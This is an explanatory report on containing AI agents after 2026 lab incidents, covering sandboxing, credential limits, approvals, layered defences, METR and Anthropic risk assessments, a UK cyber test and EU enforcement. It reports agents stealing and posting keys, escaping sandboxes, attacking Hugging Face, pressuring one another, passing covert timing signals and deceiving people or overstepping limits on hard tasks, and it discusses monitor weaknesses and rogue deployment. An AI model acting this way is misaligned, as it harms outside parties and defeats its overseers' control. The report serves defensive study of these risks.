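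OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, then went further in October by moving to offline environments, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the models now browse a cached copy of the web throughout their training. Anthropic had cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier. OpenAI still can't isolate its tests completely, because they need some outside links to run and to be monitored.

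A cached copy of the web goes out of date, and an agent can't use it to practise booking a real flight. But the agent also can't harm a website's owner by acting on a stored page.

### Narrowing access

The company can limit the coding agent's access to the repository but can't remove it, because the agent has to change code to fix bugs. A task-specific credential covers only what one job requires, and a short-lived one expires soon afterwards. If a bug involves customer records, the engineer could issue a credential that lets the agent read ten invented records for an hour. The agent could still test its fix, and a stolen copy of the credential would be nearly useless after that hour.

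Limiting an agent's credentials to what each task requires works best for data and tools that the agent needs only occasionally. The main drawback is the effort of working out those requirements. If the engineer grants too little access, the job fails halfway through, and after a few such failures people tend to issue broader credentials than the task needs.

A company can also let an agent use a credential without holding it. The agent sends its request to a relay outside the sandbox, and the relay adds the key if the request is allowed. Anthropic applies part of this idea in its guidance for outside testers, where it tells them to keep the keys for the model's programming interface (API) outside the test environment. OpenAI's agents found keys and posted them on a message board, which an agent can't do with a key it has never seen. An agent could still misuse the relay during its run, so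 the relay needs its own limits.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced standing access, meaning permissions that stay active whether or not anyone is using them. In a security effort that began in April, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. OpenAI has reduced standing access in its research environment.

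### Isolating what remains

Isolation lets the agent keep its tools but puts a barrier between them and everything else. It suits inherently broad access, such as the ability to run any code the agent writes, because nobody can list in advance which programs are safe.

Since 20 July, OpenAI has required a small virtual machine, or micro-VM, for every workload in the research environment where the July agents ran. Micro-VMs provide a stronger barrier, but they use extra memory and start more slowly, which adds up over many thousands of runs, and some software doesn't work well inside them.

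OpenAI now puts two layers of network control around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. An agent that took over its sandbox and rewrote the first set of rules would still be subject to the second. OpenAI also added controls meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network boundary, after agents with stolen credentials created public entry points in its cloud on 19 July. Those entry points may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to internet traffic.

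Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so an engineer has to open each connection deliberately. If the clusters allowed traffic by default, any connection that engineers forgot to block would stay open. RAND also recommends automatically blocking suspicious traffic in both directions, which could catch misuse of a connection that the company has to allow.

Defenders can isolate an agent without moving it to a separate machine. *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Inside the Codex Sandbox; Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands on a user's own computer within limits on files and network access. The agent can work in the user's existing set-up, which preserves much of its usefulness. However, the user controls the limits and may loosen them after repeated interruptions.

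### Requiring approval

Some necessary actions, such as deleting records or releasing software to customers, are too dangerous to leave to the agent. The system can block these until a person approves them. Joint approval requires at least two people, so an agent that deceives one of them still can't proceed. An earlier OpenAI security design required several people to approve any grant of access to model weights, according to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training*.

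The main drawback of human approval is the time it takes. If the coding agent makes 200 requests a day and two engineers each spend two minutes on every request, they spend more than 13 hours in total, and will probably soon approve requests without reading them. If only four of the 200 could do lasting damage, reviewing only those takes 16 minutes in total. Approval is therefore most useful for rare actions that are hard to undo. The engineers also need to see the command itself, since the agent's summary of it could be wrong.

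Codex has an automatic version called auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI tested auto-review on a set of runs from the July incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. A model can review far more requests than two engineers can, but it may share the agent's faults.

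### Limiting the damage

The remaining measures are for when everything else has failed. The software company can keep backups that the agent's accounts can't delete, cap what the agent can spend in a day, practise replacing its keys quickly, and give each run its own copy of the package cache.

OpenAI says it designed its new research environment for the possibility that an attacker has taken over a workload, a service or a whole machine. Even an attacker who controls a whole cluster should have few or no ways out of it. Anthropic has made its internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate. Without such a check, a service may trust any request from inside the network, including one from a machine that an agent controls.

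These measures rarely hinder an agent that is doing its job properly, but the company has to pay for and maintain them. They also work better against some harms than others. A backup can restore a deleted database but can't make a leaked one secret again, so the company should rely more on removal and narrowing for confidential data.

### Testing the repairs

Even after defenders fix a system, several unrelated changes made over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company is therefore building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly and check that the important boundaries still hold.

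Before it resumed frontier training in October, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models test the new defences by trying to get online, cross internal boundaries and pass messages between isolated tasks. OpenAI says the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Constantin reports that some agents combined several bugs to escape the micro-VMs, and that others passed signals between separate machines through timing in the hardware they shared. OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and to several open-source projects that other companies use for isolation. It also began monitoring for the hidden signals. The only sure way to prevent them would be to give every run its own hardware, which would be very expensive.

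OpenAI said the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. This is only partly reassuring, because the agents were OpenAI's own models. Engineers can reproduce and fix an escape that a model finds, but if it finds none, they have to trust that it tried, and a misaligned model might not have.

Anthropic asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this trial closely, and it takes place offline, ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluation itself should allow outside connections only to the model's API, and the tester should verify this every time.

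That last check is probably the most valuable, because it doesn't depend on the model's effort. It would have exposed the open connection behind Anthropic's own incidents. If an evaluation does need the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. Anthropic says it also follows these rules internally. The rules don't apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards on.

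### How much a second layer adds

Before its incidents, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A second layer can stop attempts that get past the first. Suppose an agent tries to reach the internet, and a rule at its sandbox and another at the cluster's gateway each fail to stop 5% of attempts. If the failures are independent, both rules fail together in 0.25% of attempts (0.05 × 0.05). Out of 10,000 attempts, 25 would succeed, compared with 500 with only one rule.

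Two layers of defense may fail for the same reason. One stolen password might control both, or both might exempt the same package service. Suppose each layer fails in 5% of attempts, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. The shared cause defeats both layers in 0.5% of attempts. The remaining failures, 4.5% for each layer, coincide by chance in about 0.2% of attempts. Both layers therefore fail together in about 0.7% of attempts, nearly three times the 0.25% expected if they were independent.

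| Arrangement | Attempts that get through | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 5% | 500 |
| Two independent layers | 0.25% | 25 |
| Two layers, a tenth of failures shared | 0.70% | 70 |
| Three layers, the same tenth shared by all | 0.51% | 51 |
| Two layers, after removing the shared cause | 0.20% | 20 |

Adding a third layer of defense with the same weakness as the first two helps much less than removing the weakness. The company should therefore look for weaknesses its existing layers share before it adds another.

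Safeguards can fail for the same reason, and this can be hard to see in advance. In Anthropic's incidents, the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, and the environment was supposed to make this true. Both safeguards depended on the same mistaken belief about the connection. Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented the incidents includes checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the runs live, either of which could have revealed the mistake.

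### Why the failure rate may not stay fixed

This example applies the same 5% probability to every attempt, regardless of earlier ones. That is reasonable for accidents, but a capable attacker learns from its failures. If it finds a flaw in the gateway, nearly all its later attempts may succeed until somebody fixes the flaw.

An agent may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time. If each of two independent layers lets through 1 attempt in 20, an agent that has to get past both in a single attempt would need 400 attempts on average. If it could keep its progress after beating the first layer, it would need about 40. OpenAI's technical report argues that, with independent controls, a group of agents must "simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls". This is true only if the defenders notice and repair the first breach before the agents get through the second layer.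 In July, OpenAI's agents could save their progress on the message board, and other runs could continue from there.

Even if the rate did stay at 0.25%, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one escape.

Finally, a rate measured with one model may be far too low for the next. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws in its defences that it doesn't yet know about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI took much the same position in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises that position as being that the July incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

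What happened in July is fairly weak evidence for this, because those sandboxes were connected to a service that was itself online. The October exercise is better evidence, since agents escaped from virtual machines that OpenAI had hardened. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing two designs and finding shared weaknesses, but the company shouldn't read 0.25% as a forecast.

### What tighter limits cost

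One objection to restricting agents is that they are valuable because they can do things, so a company that keeps restricting them will end up with little more than a chatbot. The recent repairs did delay training and take up computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. Including the 11 days in September, OpenAI lost about 25 days of its most advanced training in little more than two months. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting to move to the new environment. Its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors.

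Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most of those teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

Much of this cost came from changing systems that were already running. The pauses ended and the engineers went back to their other work, so these figures are weak evidence of how much less useful an agent is once the limits are in place. A company that sets narrow limits before deploying its first agent would avoid much of this cost, but OpenAI has to pay for the monitoring as long as it runs the models.

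The usual reply to the objection is that much of an agent's access is there for convenience. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. It had let research workloads use the package service and the live web because some tasks needed packages or browsing, but it has since found ways to train its most advanced models without the old service or live pages. It also restored a limited way to run code fairly soon after the first shutdown. Some of the access was evidently replaceable, though replacing it took months.

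A software company can check whether its agent needs all its permissions. Suppose the agent has 40 and used only 12 of them last month. Removing the other 28 would not have affected its work that month. One of them might be vital in an emergency, so the company would need a quick way to grant it again, but it has no reason to leave all 28 active in the meantime.

The objection is much stronger for an agent that administers servers or deploys software, because it uses its dangerous permissions every day and can't do its job without them. The company would have to rely on isolation, approval of the few irreversible actions, and limits on the damage the agent can do, and would still face more risk than it does from the coding agent. People disagree about whether agents need such access in most jobs, but a company can delete unused passwords without settling that dispute.

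Companies may also weigh these downsides badly. OpenAI bears the delays that tighter limits cause, but Hugging Face bore part of the harm from OpenAI's weak sandbox. A company that considers only its own losses will probably choose looser limits than the people its agents can reach would want.

### Why instructions don't replace barriers

Instructions take far less work than any of these measures, and they can be surprisingly effective. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, the rate of attacks on infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when models ran with OpenAI's production instructions and software instead of the shorter, generic instructions it gives its research models in tests. The production instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. (OpenAI's technical report credits the drop to Codex's setup in one passage and to ChatGPT's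 in another.)

A reduction that large is well worth adding a few paragraphs of text and some existing software, and any operator should do so. However, "could drop" describes a possible result, and the typical reduction may be smaller. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the software together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

A more fundamental problem is that an instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a barrier is supposed to hold whatever the model decides. If an agent may be misaligned, defenders can't count on it to obey, even if its average over many runs is good. In July, the agents' instructions already limited them to one intended vulnerability, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face anyway.

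Other text an agent reads can also undermine an instruction. OpenAI describes an agent that set out to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after recognising that its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another into unintended behaviour. A working firewall rule would have blocked the connection whatever the agents wrote to each other.

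Long runs add to the problem. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents and rebuilt the safeguards in layers. One weakness it needed to correct was the model's poor memory for instructions.

Production safeguards are also often missing from capability tests, where a barrier matters most. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns different protections to each stage: sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment once customers have the model. Capability tests belong to the research stage. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in the incidents it disclosed in July, but the tests ran without those safeguards. It calls such testing safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

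## What assessments say about the remaining risk

Some risk remains even after an operator has closed the routes it can and narrowed the rest. In 2026, several organisations tried to judge how much risk remained from the agents that AI companies use internally, which tend to have the widest access.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts evidence about AI agents into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent could take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards.

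Suppose the software company's coding agent still has the forgotten database password on its machine. Its skill at copying the records without setting off an alarm counts as means, its willingness to copy them as motive, and the password, the open connection and any gaps in the monitoring as opportunity.

Describing the attack surface therefore mostly means describing opportunity. The engineer could list the coding agent's routes and safeguards without knowing the agent's goals. Opportunity is also the easiest thing for the company to change, because an engineer can delete a password in a minute, while the model's skills and inclinations largely come from its developer.

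But the three overlap. A safeguard that stops one model may not stop a more capable one, so the same settings can give the more capable agent more opportunity. OpenAI's package service looked reasonably secure until agents found previously unknown flaws in it. The configuration can also affect motive, as when an agent given an impossible task starts looking for ways out of its sandbox.

### Agents inside four companies

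METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It asked whether the agents could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, and how well that deployment would withstand the company's security and monitoring. Rogue deployment is one of the harm pathways on Anthropic's lists, and it could make others easier because nobody would be supervising the agents.

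Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR also used its own tests, public research and the results of an exercise in which one of its researchers tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed AI agents' capabilities using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. In one benchmark, they recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding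 of what an adversary would do, all of which a rogue deployment would need in order to last.

METR judged agents' motives mainly from incidents, which it took from public reports, companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. However, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that cheats on a task might start extra copies of itself to get the work done, but it has no obvious reason to keep them running afterwards.

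The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and METR found weaknesses in them. METR thought the models of the time would struggle to exploit these weaknesses, because they needed written reasoning to solve hard problems and a monitor could read that reasoning.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

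Both of those limits depend on the company realising that it has something to investigate. OpenAI's incident in the summer was a rough test of this. OpenAI had started the runs itself but hadn't permitted what the agents did in them, so it wasn't quite a rogue deployment. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and took nine days to shut down the last known version of the research models, which fits METR's conclusion. But agents had first got online through the package service about eight weeks before anyone made that link, and the likely outcome of an investigation offers little reassurance if a company is slow to start one.

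METR also predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

### Why Anthropic raised its rating

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating concerns catastrophic harm, so a wiped database or a leaked password would hardly affect it. It covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2.

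Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so it made the change partly out of caution. However, it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which Mythos 5 deceived and pressured strangers.

Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, and much of the argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned across most of its behaviour without anyone knowing, partly because it has never found such a model. This reasoning works only if such a model couldn't have hidden its misalignment, because otherwise Anthropic would probably have found nothing whether or not one existed.

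Another claim concerns harm that Anthropic could reverse if it noticed in time. The argument has four steps:

1. A misaligned model would probably have to make many attempts.
2. Many of those attempts would happen where monitors were running.
3. The monitors would probably catch at least one.
4. Staff would then probably limit the harm.

If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given the steps before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time. Anthropic claims only that such harm is "likely to be mitigated", which is suitably modest. Its own break-ins are a reason for concern about the second and third steps, because its security work had neglected evaluations and nobody noticed the break-ins for months. They don't directly refute Anthropic's claim, which is about internal use rather than evaluations.

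Anthropic is less confident about its safeguards in the worst case, where a model has severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects most of what it does. It calls mitigation in that case only "somewhat likely" and relies more on such misalignment being improbable. It also acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

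### METR's reasons for agreeing

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree with the rating that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

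This verdict was more guarded than the one in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR agreed then that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found some of the supporting claims weak.

The October review was also limited. METR describes it as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it is a second opinion on a written argument. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

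METR's reason for agreeing matters because a developer can try to keep its safeguards strong as its models improve, but making models more capable is its business. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic. If it did, there is a 1% chance that it would be capable enough, and then a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the next model has the same inclinations and faces the same safeguards, but its chance of being capable enough is 50%. The risk is now 1 in 200, although nothing has gone wrong with the company's alignment training or its security. (The figures are invented, and in practice the safeguards would probably fail more often against the better model.)

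METR found signs in November that capabilities were advancing quickly. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If AI speeds up AI research, any assessment that depends on models having limited capabilities will go out of date sooner.

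### A hardened network in December

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports a test of whether models could find and exploit a way through a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, by themselves. Security specialists had drawn up a threat model for the network and reviewed its design, and the builders hadn't deliberately planted a route in. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that the network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and that experts took five months to build it with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

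GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still be below 100%, but a model with a true rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power. Staff who watch for unexplained use of chips would probably not notice a run this small.

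In some ways, the test conditions made the network easier to break into. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The table compares these conditions with those of an agent working inside a company.

| Condition | In the test | Inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards | Off | Usually on for customers, but often off in a developer's own hacking tests |
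| Defenders | None | Monitors and staff, of varying quality |
| Starting access | More than the institute intended | Often broad, because the agent needs it for its work |
| Routes in | None planted | None planted, but perhaps a forgotten password or an open connection |

The lack of defenders is the biggest difference, because an agent that would be easy to detect can still pass a test in which nobody is monitoring it. The head start seems less important here, because a misaligned agent in deployment would have one too.

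The result doesn't contradict METR's October review, which covered another company's models as they stood in July. It also doesn't remove every limit METR had relied on. In the spring, METR found that agents were weak at stealth and at predicting their adversaries, and a network without defenders doesn't test either skill. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore be excellent at breaking in and still be unable to avoid an investigation.

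The Zero Energy results show how quickly a limit on capability can disappear. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, never got through Zero Energy. By December, two of its successors had succeeded in every completed run. Anyone who had rated OpenAI's agents low-risk in July because they couldn't defeat a hardened network would have needed a new reason by then.

METR's spring assessment also relied on monitors being able to read a model's reasoning, but the UK institute reported in December that this reasoning was becoming a less dependable signal. The evidence on motive is somewhat better. Mythos 5.2 did far better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's weakened sandbox, although Mythos 5.2 may have recognised that it was being tested.

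Defenders have to plan for attackers with these skills, whether those attackers are their own agents or outsiders with a similar model. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

### Voluntary assessments and their terms

METR needed the consent of the four companies it examined in the spring exercise. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without a public explanation. The companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished details, and METR disclosed redactions to readers only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR kept the right to publish the overall report without the companies' approval, which it had lacked in some earlier work.

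METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader replied that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stands by its conclusions, but because it was open about the terms it worked under, readers can at least give them less weight.

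Redactions can make the conclusions hard to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. This may be a good reason, since publishing the details could speed up the progress that worries METR, but readers still have to trust METR's account of much of what it saw.

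### What the EU can require

A developer could quietly withdraw from METR's process, but a government with a law that covers AI models can compel it to cooperate. US insider-risk programmes mostly cover people, but the European Union's AI Act sets rules on transparency and risk reduction for AI developers. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

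*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the summer's break-ins had become the first test of these powers. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. By early December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to Bloomberg's sources. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

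The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already disputing the law's reach in October, because both companies' models broke out during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

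The lawyers have a point, since a company has to be able to study a dangerous capability before deciding whether to sell a model that has it. But a broad exemption would cover tests in which developers switch off safeguards, and perhaps some internal research use. Anthropic thinks the misalignment it knows about is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through customers' use. The exemption would leave the Commission with clear authority over a model's safest configuration but much less over its riskiest ones.

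Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, but a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. The exemption fits those few less well, because their part in the incident is harder to treat as research alone.

If the Commission opens an investigation in January, it will examine events from the previous summer or earlier. OpenAI has since shut down the research model, and its newest models can do things that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. To learn how much risk those newer models pose, the Commission would have to evaluate them as well.
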